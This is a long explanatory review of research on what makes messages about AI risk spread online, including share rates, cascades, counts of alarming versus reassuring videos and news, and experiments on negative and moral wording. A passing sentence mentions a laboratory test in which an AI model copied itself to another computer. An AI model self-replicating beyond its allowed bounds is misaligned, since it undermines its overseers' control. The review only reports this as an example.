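# What makes messages about AI risk spread online, and whether accuracy helps or hinders them

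## What it means for a message about AI to spread

Much of the public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) takes place on news sites and social media, where warnings that the technology will destroy jobs or end human life appear alongside assurances that it is useful and under control. A few of these messages reach millions of people, but most reach almost nobody. Researchers want to know why, and in particular whether accuracy helps or hinders a message's spread.

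An alarming message is one whose main point is that AI does or will do serious harm, such as a post warning that chatbots will put most junior lawyers out of work by 2030. A reassuring message is one whose main point is that AI is useful, controllable or less powerful than people fear, such as a video in which a radiologist explains that the software finds tumours she would have missed and leaves the diagnosis to her. Either kind of message can be true or false. One text can also contain both. For example, an essay might spend ten paragraphs on AI-designed viruses and then argue that checks on DNA orders would stop most of them. Whether it counts as alarming or reassuring depends on what a reader takes the main point to be, and people may share a screenshot that shows only one half.

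### Three kinds of statement

A message's accuracy depends on the statements in it, and different kinds of statement need different checks. A factual claim says that something has happened or is true, for instance that a company cut 4,000 support jobs after it installed a chatbot. Company filings or staff records can show whether it is true. A belief report describes what a person or group thinks, such as "most AI researchers expect machines to outdo humans at every task by 2050". The check is a survey or the person's own words. The report is accurate if the researchers do expect this, even if they turn out to be wrong about the machines. A forecast says what will happen, and only later events can confirm or refute it.

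Some forecasts have a date, such as the one about junior lawyers, which will be fairly easy to judge in 2030. Nobody can yet judge a forecast that AI will one day wipe out humanity, or that it never will. Forecasts given as probabilities are harder to judge, since ten years without a disaster do not refute someone who put the chance at one in ten. Fact-checkers can still examine the reasons and quotations in a post. If it bases its prediction on a laboratory test in which a model copied itself to another computer, they can read the report of that test. If it quotes a scientist, they can look up what the scientist said. The forecast may still come true even if the post fails both checks.

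### Reach, engagement, sharing and belief

"Spread" can refer to several quantities that people often confuse. Reach is the number of times a post or video appeared on a screen, which platforms report as views or impressions. Engagement is what people do with a post they see, whether they like it, reply, share, quote, click or keep watching. The share rate is shares divided by views, which separates people's willingness to pass a post on from how often it was shown.

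A post can get more shares than another even though its viewers are less likely to share it. In an invented example, a celebrity's post gets 1,000,000 views and 2,000 shares, while an unknown account's post gets 50,000 views and 1,000 shares. The celebrity's post gets twice as many shares, but its share rate is 0.2 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the other post. This tenfold difference does not prove that the unknown account's message is more appealing, because its viewers may have been mostly people who already agreed with it.

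In real data, too, a post can rank high on one measure of spread and not on another. *Evaluating the effect of viral news on social media engagement* (Sangiorgio, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) scored 43.4 million Facebook posts by European news outlets on two measures: shares relative to the outlet's followers, and total interactions. It classed a post as viral if it scored more than three standard deviations above average on both. Only 9,514 posts did, about one in 4,600, and others passed one threshold but not the other. The overlap is small even though shares count toward both measures. On TikTok, *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) found no sign of a moderate or large gap in reach between the two sides of three political disputes, yet oppositional posts drew more reactions per view.

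Engagement also affects reach. A feed that ranks posts scores each one by predicting how likely a user is to take each action, such as replying, and multiplying each prediction by a ranking weight. A heavy weight on replies favours posts that start arguments. For paid videos, analysts sometimes want a measure closer to value for money, such as quality-adjusted viewer-minutes, which are the minutes watched multiplied by scores for the audience, the fidelity of the message and its relevance.

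These numbers don't measure belief. *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* found that a headline's truth had a large effect on whether people judged it accurate but little effect on whether they meant to share it. In one example from the research, reported in The Psychologist, 15.7 per cent of Republicans rated a false headline about migrants arrested with suicide vests as accurate, but 51.1 per cent would consider sharing it. Most participants still thought it extremely important to share only accurate news. A heavily shared post about AI doom is therefore poor evidence of how many people expect doom.

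### Broadcasts and chains

A cascade is an original post and all the reposts that descend from it. Two cascades of the same size can have different shapes. Suppose Ana posts a warning about AI and four people repost it. In a broadcast, Ben, Carla, Dev and Eve all repost directly from Ana. In a chain, Ben reposts from Ana, Carla from Ben, Dev from Carla and Eve from Dev.

Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed a number that captures the difference. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of accounts in a cascade, where distance means the number of repost links on the shortest path between them. For a cascade of n accounts, with d(i, j) as the distance between accounts i and j:

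structural virality = [sum of d(i, j) over all i and j] ÷ [n × (n − 1)]

Five accounts make ten pairs. (The formula counts every pair twice, which doesn't change the average.) In the broadcast, Ana is one link away from each of the others, which gives four pairs at distance 1. The other six pairs are at distance 2 because their paths run through her. The distances add up to 16, so the average is 1.6. The chain has four pairs at distance 1, three at distance 2, two at distance 3 and one at distance 4, which add up to 20, for an average of 2.0. The gap is small with five accounts, but with 1,000 the average is just under 2 for the broadcast and about 334 for the chain.

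Most cascades are tiny. Goel and colleagues followed about a billion of them on Twitter, from links posted in 2011 and 2012, and found that the average size was 1.3 accounts and roughly one in 4,000 reached 100. Among the largest cascades of pictures and videos, with 10,000 reposts or more, the median structural virality was below 3, which means that posts that "went viral" had usually had one very large broadcast. The data predate Twitter's algorithmic ranking of its main feed, so the proportions may differ now.

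Spread is network-driven when people post about a topic because accounts they follow did, and external when they react directly to an event or a news report. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) estimates the external part by counting how many users began to post about an event when no one they followed was posting about it. Some of these users may still have met the topic on Bluesky through a recommended post or a search, so "external" here means outside the network of follows.

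### How researchers study spread

The main methods answer different questions.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword sample | How many posts use certain words, and when | Posts that make the same point in other words or in pictures |
| Labelling by a language model | Topic and tone of far more posts than people could read | Whether a post is true, unless someone checks its claims |
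| Cascade tracing | Who reposted from whom, how far and how fast | Why people reposted, or who saw the post and ignored it |
| Randomised headline test | Whether a change of wording changes people's willingness to share | What the same people would do in their own feeds |
| Feed experiment | How a ranking system, or a change to it, alters what users see and do | What would happen if the change applied to everyone at once |
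| Survey | What people believe and remember seeing | What they in fact saw, or whether it changed their minds |

Most studies combine two or more of these, and the errors of one step carry into the next. In studying the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, Huynh and colleagues counted a post as on topic if it contained "deepseek" or "deep seek". This rule would miss a post about "that Chinese chatbot" and include spam that contained either term. To find communities on Bluesky with a stake in AI, they searched for lists of recommended accounts and ran the lists' names and descriptions through a text classifier. They then reviewed the AI lists by hand, partly because some groups of artists oppose AI without saying so.

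Labels also depend on the instructions given to the model. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used automated accounts that posed as American users, recorded what the feed served them, and had a language model sort each video by topic and stance using the information attached to it. One instruction assigned the stance "support" to anything related to Trump or the Republicans, which, read literally, includes videos attacking Trump. A count of AI videos could be wrong for the same reason if the model labelled every mention of job losses as alarming, even in videos that call the losses a myth. Researchers usually guard against this by labelling a random sample by hand and comparing those labels with the model's. The reliability of a count, even one of 25,000 videos, depends on how closely the two sets of labels agree.

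Cascade tracing, used in a much-cited study of true and false rumours on Twitter, records real behaviour but does not establish its causes. Frightening posts, for example, may travel far because they are frightening or because large accounts like to post them. In a randomised headline test, researchers show people different versions at random, so any difference in sharing must come from the wording or from chance. But the setting is artificial, because participants' friends can't see what they share. A retelling chain, an experiment in which each person passes a message on to the next, has the same strength and weakness, and it can also show which details people drop or add.

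### What researchers do not get to see

Platforms hold most of the data, and access has narrowed. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its widely used research tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Sangiorgio's team drew its Facebook posts from CrowdTangle, so nobody can now repeat the study in the same way.

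The official replacements are incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, recorded every post that two test accounts received during election campaigns, then requested the same posts through the platforms' research interfaces. They retrieved about 75 per cent of the TikTok posts and 50 per cent of the Instagram posts. The TikTok figure is consistent with an earlier test, *TikTok's Research API* (2025), in which the interface at first returned nothing for 70,239 of some 260,000 videos. The Instagram figure is partly out of date because Meta then excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. It has since lowered the minimum to 100, which would exclude only 2.5 per cent of the same posts.

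Deleted posts are a harder problem. Within weeks, 18 to 23 per cent of the TikTok posts in Bekavac and Mayer's sample had disappeared, and between 32 and 42 per cent of these had already passed 100,000 plays. Political posts disappeared more often than others. If platforms remove false videos about AI faster than true ones, a researcher who collects the data a month later will find a more accurate set of videos than the one people watched.

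European law may give researchers more access to platform data. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted a plan from X. It had earlier fined the company €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researchers' access. According to Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, X has six months to carry out the plan, which leaves open how much data researchers will get. A separate procedure covers platforms' internal data, but Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that nobody had obtained any by May.

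Platforms also count views differently. X's *About view counts* says that a post's total includes views by any logged-in user, that repeat views can count, and that people's views of their own posts count too. TikTok's glossary for advertisers, *Video play*, counts a view when a video starts to play and excludes replays. Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame, even when a video starts automatically because a cursor passed over it, and it now calls the older, stricter measure an "engaged view" (YouTube, 2026). Share rates are therefore not comparable across sites, and YouTube view counts from before and after the change are not comparable either. Bluesky is attractive for tracing cascades because anyone can collect its public posts free and almost immediately, as NetLab UFRJ's *Bluesky* confirms. However, it supplies no view counts, according to Oktopost's *Bluesky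 Metrics*, so nobody can compute a share rate there.

The last source of error is studying only the posts that went viral, which are easier to find than those that didn't. Suppose that 80 of the 100 most viral posts about AI are alarming. Whether alarm helped them spread depends on how common it was among all the posts, including those that failed. If 5,000 of 10,000 posts were alarming, then 1.6 per cent of alarming posts went viral against 0.4 per cent of the rest, and alarm looks like a great help. If 8,000 were alarming, the rate is 1 per cent for both groups, and alarm made no difference. If 9,000 were alarming, the rate is 0.9 per cent against 2 per cent, and alarm was a handicap. Likewise, a collection of famous falsehoods about AI cannot show that falsehood made them famous. To avoid this problem, Goel and colleagues started from a billion cascades rather than hand-picked hits, which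 may be too rare to be representative.

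## How much AI content is alarming: counts of videos and news stories

In *Memes > Doom* (June 2026), Stanford University political scientist Andy Hall and his collaborators tried to measure how much alarm about AI people come across when they scroll through videos. They collected about 25,000 videos posted on TikTok and YouTube in 2026, with more than 2 billion views between them. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered videos against it by roughly 3 to 1.

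### Hall's count of TikTok and YouTube

The team searched both sites for keywords related to positive or negative feelings about AI and transcribed the videos with Whisper, a speech-to-text program. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, then sorted the videos in several passes. They first removed irrelevant videos and judged the stance of the rest. Next, they rechecked those judgements under stricter rules, dropping doubtful videos rather than risking wrong labels. In a final pass, they assigned topics from a fixed list. The researchers checked samples by hand to decide how confident a model had to be before they accepted its label.

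After watching many of the videos, Hall decided that "positive" and "negative" were poor names for the two camps and called them "adopters" and "resisters". Someone who shows off an AI-made film clip is an adopter even if she has no opinion about the technology. The team weighted topics by reach, so each percentage below is a share of one camp's views, not of all 25,000 videos.

| Adopter topic | Share of adopter views | Resister topic | Share of resister views |
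|---|---|---|---|
| AI memes and effects | 43% | Creative theft | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education and learning | 8% | General hatred of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

The topics listed account for 96 per cent of adopter views but only 81 per cent of resister views. Education drew 8 per cent of adopter views, and existential risk (the danger that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) drew 8 per cent of resister views. If adopter views outnumber resister views by 3 to 1, as the videos do, education had about three times as many views as existential risk. Existential risk would then account for about 2 per cent of all views, job losses for about 3 per cent and memes for about 32 per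 cent.

The resisters' complaints differ from what politicians and AI companies discuss. The largest group objects to AI art as theft, and Hall found signs that this group is organised, including shared hashtags and coordinated requests to have AI content taken down. Videos about jobs were often personal and blamed a named executive or "tech bros". On TikTok, they dealt more with manual and service work than with the office jobs AI companies have warned about. The existential-risk videos were closest to the expert debate, since many of the most popular ones showed well-known figures such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton giving their views. Others were home-made, such as a TikTok warning that AI "can be very demonic".

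### What the 3 to 1 ratio measures

An adopter video doesn't necessarily carry a reassuring message about AI. A clip of dancing AI pandas contains no claim about whether AI is useful or under control, and memes like this are the largest adopter topic. One reader objected that *Memes > Doom* confused using AI to make a video with having a good opinion of AI. Excluding memes would cut the ratio from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1.

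Not every resister video is alarming either. "I hate AI" videos may express disgust without warning of any harm, and a video that teaches viewers to spot a deepfake contains both a threat and a remedy. The topics most plainly about harm are deepfakes, jobs, existential risk and data centres. Together they make up 46 per cent of resister views, or about 12 per cent of views in both camps. Adding creative theft raises the share of views in both camps to 17 per cent. There is no matching figure for reassuring videos, because the topic list had no category for videos that argue that AI is safe or that the fears are exaggerated.

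The keywords are a more serious problem, because a search will find more adopters if its positive phrases are more numerous or more common in captions than its negative ones. The ratio therefore depends on a choice the researchers made before they had seen any videos. The shares within each camp are less affected, but a list that included "AI art theft" and no phrase about electricity bills would still make data centres look unimportant. Transcription may also have worked badly for the biggest topic, because many meme clips have music and no speech, which leaves a language model little text to analyse apart from a title or caption.

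Another reader pointed out that the labels describe the creators, not the audience. A video with 2 million views and a comment section full of insults about "AI slop" counts as adoption, just like one that viewers loved. AI also makes videos cheap to produce, so the ratio may partly reflect how much creators can produce. A view of a ten-second clip also counts as much as a view of an hour-long documentary. Warnings might well make up a larger share of minutes watched, because interviews and documentaries tend to be long, but Hall did not report viewing time.

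One critic counted 271 million views for channels about existential risk, six times the 45 million that the study found for the topic. Both figures can be right, because a channel's total includes every video it has published, from any year and on any subject. The study counted only individual videos from 2026 that matched the keywords and that the models then classified as being about existential risk. A film from 2025 with 10 million views would add to the first number but not to the second, and so would a 2026 film excluded by the strict second pass. The channel count also leaves out warnings on general-interest channels, such as the paid collaboration that brought the campaign group ControlAI 1.6 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Replacing 45 million with 271 million in the table would raise existential risk from 8 per cent of resister views to about a third,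 but the comparison would be fair only if someone also added up the lifetime views of channels about art, memes and job-hunting.

The ratio seems to clash with opinion polls. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports a Pew Research Center finding that more American adults expect AI to affect them and society badly than expect it to affect them well. In a Gallup poll in May, 71 per cent said they would oppose a new AI data centre in their area. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, has suggested several ways to reconcile the ratio with such polls, including that the same people use AI and dislike it. Pew's finding that half of American adults now use a chatbot gives this some support. If 71 per cent would oppose a data centre and 50 per cent use a chatbot, at least 21 per cent must do both. This is only a partial test, because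 opposing a building nearby is weaker than disliking AI. The people who make and watch AI videos may also be unusually keen on the technology, or feeds may show memes to people who did not ask for them. These explanations are compatible, and Hall's data cannot distinguish between them. Hall wrote that the ratio does not mean that sentiment towards AI is positive overall.

### How negative the news is

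News stories about AI are more often negative in North America than elsewhere, but so are North American stories about other topics. Piper and Pearman (2026) compared the two kinds of story in *The Many Morals of AI*. They collected 48,201 articles that matched a search for AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. GPT-4o identified 8,924 in which AI was a central topic. For comparison, they drew 1,000 articles per region from the rest, which mentioned AI in passing or matched the search by accident (as "Air India" did). Language models then labelled each article negative, neutral or positive.

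AI articles were somewhat less likely to be negative than the comparison articles. In North America, the estimated probability that an article was negative was 33.1 per cent for AI articles and 40.8 per cent for comparison articles. In the other regions, it was 12.8 to 14.7 per cent for AI articles and 14.9 to 24.5 per cent for comparison articles. North American articles were more likely to be negative in both groups, so the 33.1 per cent does not by itself show that American and Canadian journalists were unusually worried about AI.

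Piper and Pearman also had the models state the moral of each story, and found cautionary morals 15.1 percentage points more common in North American AI articles than in those from other regions. The gap fell to 5.0 points when they compared articles of the same tone. That adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because a warning about AI is a reason to label an article negative. The comparison with other news is better evidence.

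Tone also varies by subject. In the North American articles, AI stories involving politics were the most negative, and those on law, media and entertainment also tended to be negative, while stories on healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance were more positive. Tone varied by subject in Denmark's business press too. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) rated 47 per cent of articles positive, 32 per cent neutral and 21 per cent negative. Articles about regulation and employees were more critical than those about strategy and technology, and trade magazines were more positive than national news media.

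*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, found a generally cautious tone and more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Such people get a lot of coverage. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* found that Sam Altman of OpenAI accounted for a third of the coverage of AI leaders in a large international sample in 2025.

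### Which dangers reporters write about

Two related studies count the harms that news articles mention. The broader one, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o found at least one negative impact of AI in 16,312 of them, or 38 per cent. Even a favourable article about a new product counts if it includes a sentence on privacy, so the share of articles mainly about a danger must be smaller.

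Of those 16,312 articles, 50.6 per cent mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and political deception. Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 32.9 per cent, existential risks in 7.2 per cent and environmental risks in 1.9 per cent. An article could fall into more than one category. Existential risk appeared in just under 3 per cent of all the AI articles collected, close to its share of roughly 2 per cent of views in Hall's data. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the first figure counts articles from 2022 to 2024 that mention the subject and the second counts views in 2026 of videos devoted to it. Still, both are low for a topic that takes up so much of the expert debate.

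The smaller categories are the least certain. When Allaham and colleagues checked GPT-4o against 1,060 statements that people had labelled, it had put 155, or 14.6 per cent, in a plainly wrong category. A few misfiled statements could noticeably change a category of 2 or 7 per cent, though they would hardly change one of 50 per cent. The sample also under-represents newspapers behind paywalls, because it includes only the articles that a program could download free, about a quarter of those it tried.

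The same team's six-country study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), shows that the kinds of harm reported vary by country. Among articles that reported harm, 44.6 per cent in South Africa dealt with socioeconomic or environmental damage, compared with 37.3 per cent in the United States and 25.1 per cent in Israel. Deliberate misuse of AI came up in 38.6 per cent of the Australian articles and 31.1 per cent of the American ones.

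In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote more about misuse than left-leaning ones (43.1 against 36.2 per cent) and less about socioeconomic and environmental damage (25.7 against 36.7 per cent). Stories in the same category could also make opposite points. On misuse, right-leaning outlets described governments making AI "woke", while left-leaning outlets described AI spreading far-right propaganda. On the safety of AI systems, left-leaning outlets tended to report that chatbots were unreliable and their safeguards easy to break, while right-leaning outlets tended to report that AI might become powerful enough to destroy humanity. These two messages would be indistinguishable in a simple count of "AI safety" stories.

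### From optimism to fear

News coverage of AI has been mostly positive. In 2016, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed thirty years of articles in The New York Times. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) reports that they found two to three times as much positive coverage as negative throughout the period. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans note in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) that worry about losing control of AI grew over those years, but so did hope for uses such as healthcare. A later review of 30 studies of AI news, cited in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, also found that coverage was largely positive, with an economic slant.

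*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles from the six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the six months after. Media attention to AI rose tenfold after the release, and articles linked AI somewhat more closely with dangers and risks. The number of alarming stories may therefore have multiplied even if their share grew only a little, and readers may notice the number more than the share.

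The most recent counts come from Carma, a media-monitoring company based in Dubai. It classed 57 per cent of coverage as optimistic in a sample of 12,000 articles from 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026) reports that fear was more common than excitement for the first time between July and September 2026, at 38 per cent against 32 per cent of 3,481 articles. The 57 and 32 per cent figures are not directly comparable, because an article can be optimistic without being excited. The mix of countries may also have changed, since the 2025 sample covered 37 markets, while Carma's *Perceptions of AI* (2026), on the first half of 2026, covered 45. The finding that fear was more common than excitement does not depend on the 2025 figure, but it is based on a single quarter.

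### The same subject in different places

Counts of videos and news stories usually differ in period, method and subject, so it is hard to tell whether the medium itself makes a difference. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this problem by holding the subject fixed. The researchers gathered 21,773 items about the use of language models in health, published between December 2022 and December 2024 as news articles, research press releases, YouTube videos, TikTok videos and Reddit posts. They scored the tone of the items with a program that counts emotional words.

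TikTok and YouTube were the most positive in tone and news the most negative, though news was neutral on average. This fits the contrast between Hall's videos and the news counts. But YouTube videos mentioned some risks about as often as news articles did. Risks to the quality of information, such as a chatbot's invented facts, appeared in 76.1 per cent of YouTube videos and 78.9 per cent of news articles. Risks to individuals, such as relying too much on AI, appeared in about 62 per cent of both. TikTok videos and Reddit posts mentioned risks much less often.

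Length explains part of this. The median YouTube transcript was 3,228 words long, compared with 898 for the median news article and 228 for the median TikTok, and someone who talks for half an hour has more chances to mention a drawback. The figures for tone and for risk also measure different things. A cheerful lecture with one caveat counts as a video that mentions risk, but few viewers would be alarmed by it.

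### Which AI topics draw views and comments on YouTube

Omeonga wa Kayembe (2025), in *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI*, studied 157 English-language YouTube videos about AI's effects on people's lives. She extracted 2,001 different keywords from the titles and descriptions, grouped the videos into themes, and checked which words were associated with more views, likes and comments.

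Two groups of words were associated with all three. One came from playful or practical videos, with words such as "lego", "animation" and "games", and the other concerned AI changing the world, with words such as "conscious", "unregulated" and "forever". This suggests that both fun and unease attract viewers. Comments were especially common on videos about disputes, such as the one over AI art. Technical terms and talk of the distant future were associated with smaller channels and a lower overall popularity score.

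The evidence is weak, however. The keywords "monopoly", "auctioning", "strategies" and "selfplay" all appear in the popular group and seem to come from the description of a single video in which an AI plays the board game Monopoly. With 2,001 keywords and only 157 videos, one popular video can make a dozen unrelated words appear to attract viewers. Omeonga wa Kayembe also chose the videos by a score built from views, likes, comments and subscribers, so the sample contains few unsuccessful videos for comparison. She left out tutorials and videos under five minutes, which removes much of what Hall counted as adoption. That may partly explain why ethical and existential risks were a theme in 23 of the 157 videos, or 15 per cent, and job losses in only six.

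## Experiments on which messages people share

Randomised headline tests can show whether the wording itself attracts an audience, which the YouTube keyword study could not. Upworthy, an American website that pioneered clickbait, ran thousands of these tests between January 2013 and April 2015 and later opened its records to researchers. Most of its headlines were about everyday life and entertainment, so the results apply to AI only if people react to AI news in much the same way.

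### Negative words in headlines

In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) compared 53,699 headlines from 12,448 of Upworthy's tests. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary, which lists "wrong", "bad" and "awful" as negative. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1 per cent. The researchers had registered both predictions before they saw the data.

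The 2.3 per cent increase is relative to the average click rate of 1.39 per cent. If 10,000 readers see an average headline, about 139 click on it, and one more negative word raises that to about 142. Three extra clicks per 10,000 readers matter to a site that shows headlines to millions of people, but they can't explain why one article gets a hundred times as many readers as another. Click rates often differed by much more between headlines with the same number of negative words. Upworthy tested four headlines for a story about a girl and some cartoons, each with one word that the dictionary counts as negative. The best, with "crushed", drew 110 clicks per 10,000 readers and the worst, with "troubling", drew 66.

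Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result with a different method in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*. They arranged Upworthy's headlines in 24,333 pairs and tried to predict the winner of each pair from the headlines' length, readability, pronouns, articles and emotional words. Their predictions were right 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Negative words helped a headline to win, and positive words had no clear effect. Pronouns such as "I" and "she" helped slightly more than negative words did.

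These experiments randomised whole headlines rather than individual words. Upworthy's editors chose the words, so a headline with "awful" in it may also be more specific than its rival, or a better cliffhanger. The Upworthy Research Archive's *About the Archive* reports evidence that 22 per cent of the tests, all from June 2013 to January 2014, did not assign readers properly at random. This turned out to be a smaller problem, as the archive's team rechecked six published studies with their authors and found no result that changed materially.

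Robertson and colleagues expected words expressing fear, anger or sadness to raise clicks on Upworthy headlines. Sad words did, but fearful words lowered clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. The effects of fear and sadness were tiny, at about 0.7 per cent for a typical difference between headlines. Moral words also lowered clicks. The researchers pointed out that clicking is private, whereas sharing is public and affects a person's reputation, so fear and anger might still make people share an article.

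People share bad news more than other news. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, matched 95,282 articles from the Daily Mail, The Guardian, The New York Times and the New York Post with the Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to them. Negative articles got 91 per cent more shares after the researchers adjusted for other features of the articles. The difference was 98 per cent on Facebook and 34 per cent on Twitter, or 61 per cent on Twitter when retweets were included. Negative articles were shared even more when they were about politicians the newspaper's readers tend to oppose.

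The 91 per cent is not comparable with Robertson's 2.3 per cent, because the first figure is for a whole article and the second is for a single word. Watson's team also compared different stories, while Upworthy compared different headlines for the same story. An article about a plane crash is negative because of the crash, and people may share it because the crash matters to them, however the journalist words it. For AI, this means news of 4,000 redundancies might spread widely even under a dull headline, while a scarier headline on a product launch might increase sharing very little.

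On some subjects, bad news has no clear advantage. In Watson's data, negative sports articles did better at some newspapers and worse at others. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that tweets about research papers got 7.5 per cent more retweets for each positive word, while negative words made no clear difference. Posts about AI research may resemble these tweets more than they resemble political news.

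### Moral and emotional words on Twitter

Moral language seems to help a post spread on Twitter, though it put Upworthy's readers off. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. The study counted "moral-emotional" words, such as "hate" and "disgust", which appear in both a dictionary of moral words and a dictionary of emotional words. By this method, "replacing illustrators with AI saves money" scores zero and "replacing illustrators with AI is disgusting" scores one.

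Each moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with 20 per cent more retweets on average, ranging from 17 to 24 per cent depending on the topic. The increases multiply, so if tweets with no such words averaged 100 retweets, similar tweets with one would average 120 and those with two would average 144. On gun control and climate change, the association was stronger among people on the same political side as the tweet's author than among people on the opposing side.

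Positive moral emotion can also be associated with more sharing, depending on the topic. In tweets about climate change, negative moral-emotional words were associated with more retweets, while positive ones had no clear association. In tweets about same-sex marriage, most of which were celebrating, each positive word was associated with 92 per cent more retweets and each negative word with 13 per cent fewer. Sad words were associated with fewer retweets on all three topics, though they had attracted clicks at Upworthy. A hopeful post about AI might therefore do well among people who are already hopeful about it.

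Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the same method to six new sets of tweets, on subjects such as COVID-19, #MeToo and the Mueller report on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Tweets with more moral-emotional words were shared more in only two of the six sets. In one of these, the COVID-19 tweets, the association disappeared after the researchers controlled for things like the author's number of followers.

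Burton and his co-authors then tested a deliberately absurd theory, that people share tweets because of the letters X, Y and Z. Tweets with more of these letters got more shares in four of the six sets, and in five of the six the letter count predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words did. The researchers used this result to argue that, with thousands of tweets and many ways to analyse them, a meaningless pattern can easily pass a test of statistical significance.

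The pattern for moral-emotional words has nevertheless held up on average. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the original study on 849,266 new messages, using a preregistered analysis plan, and found that sharing increased by 15 per cent per word. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and estimated an increase of 12 per cent, with a margin of error from 6 to 19 per cent. This is smaller than the original 20 per cent, as estimates from replications often are.

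Newer methods give much larger estimates. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) reanalysed nine of the earlier sets of tweets, using a language model to detect moral content. Moral content was associated with more retweets in seven of them. In the COVID-19 tweets, the ratio rose from 1.15 with a dictionary to 3.35 with the model. The model's labels matched human labels 72 per cent of the time, compared with 68 to 70 per cent for the dictionaries, so better labels are unlikely to explain the whole increase. Part of it may come from a difference in units, if the model labelled whole tweets while the dictionary counted words.

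None of these Twitter studies varied the words at random. People who write "disgusting" may have angrier followers than people who don't, or may post when a topic is already in the news. The 12 per cent is a fair estimate of how much more sharing goes with a moral-emotional word, but it is unknown how much adding one to a finished post would increase sharing.

### Why frightening messages can lose on reach and win on sharing

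Experiments that tested fear directly have had conflicting results. In *Sharing health risk messages on social media* (2020), 214 Americans read health warnings that described either a high or a low threat. The high-threat warnings and the feeling of fear itself both made them more willing to share. In two studies reported in *When Fear Backfires*, Cheung-Blunden and Zhou (2025) found instead that emotionality reduced the online sharing of threatening messages. They also found a mismatch between intentions and behaviour. The two results may therefore be compatible, because the first experiment measured only what people said they would do.

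Emotional wording may also make a message less convincing. *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims* (Phillips, Wang and colleagues, 2025) challenges the common assumption that emotional appeals make falsehoods more believable. Adding frightening words to a false claim about AI might lead more people to share it even though fewer believe it.

*Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (Shin and Chaudhary, 2026) measured how often people actually shared frightening videos about food. The researchers collected 97,234 TikTok videos about food and nutrition and used a language model to classify each one by whether it stirred up unnecessary fear. A typical fear video opens with "You're being poisoned" and promises the most shocking food at the end. The median fear video had 1,033 views, compared with 2,741 for the others, but its share rate was 2.3 times as high, at 0.142 per cent against 0.061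 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for views, length, year and the type of search term used to find the video, the ratio was 1.7, or 2.05 by a different statistical method.

Viewers shared fear videos about once every 700 views and other food videos about once every 1,640 views. With the median number of views and the median share rate for its group, a fear video would get 1.5 shares and another food video would get 1.7. In this rough comparison, the fear videos' higher share rate almost makes up for their smaller audience.

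Shares are too rare for the extra sharing to bring in a larger audience. Even if every share brought ten new viewers, which is probably generous for a link that often goes to one friend, the fear video's audience would grow by 1.4 per cent and the other video's by 0.6 per cent, far too little to close a gap of 62 per cent. Most views must come from somewhere else, chiefly TikTok's recommendation feed. The feed can respond to likes and viewing time as well as shares, depending on its ranking weights, and the fear videos got slightly fewer likes per view than the others.

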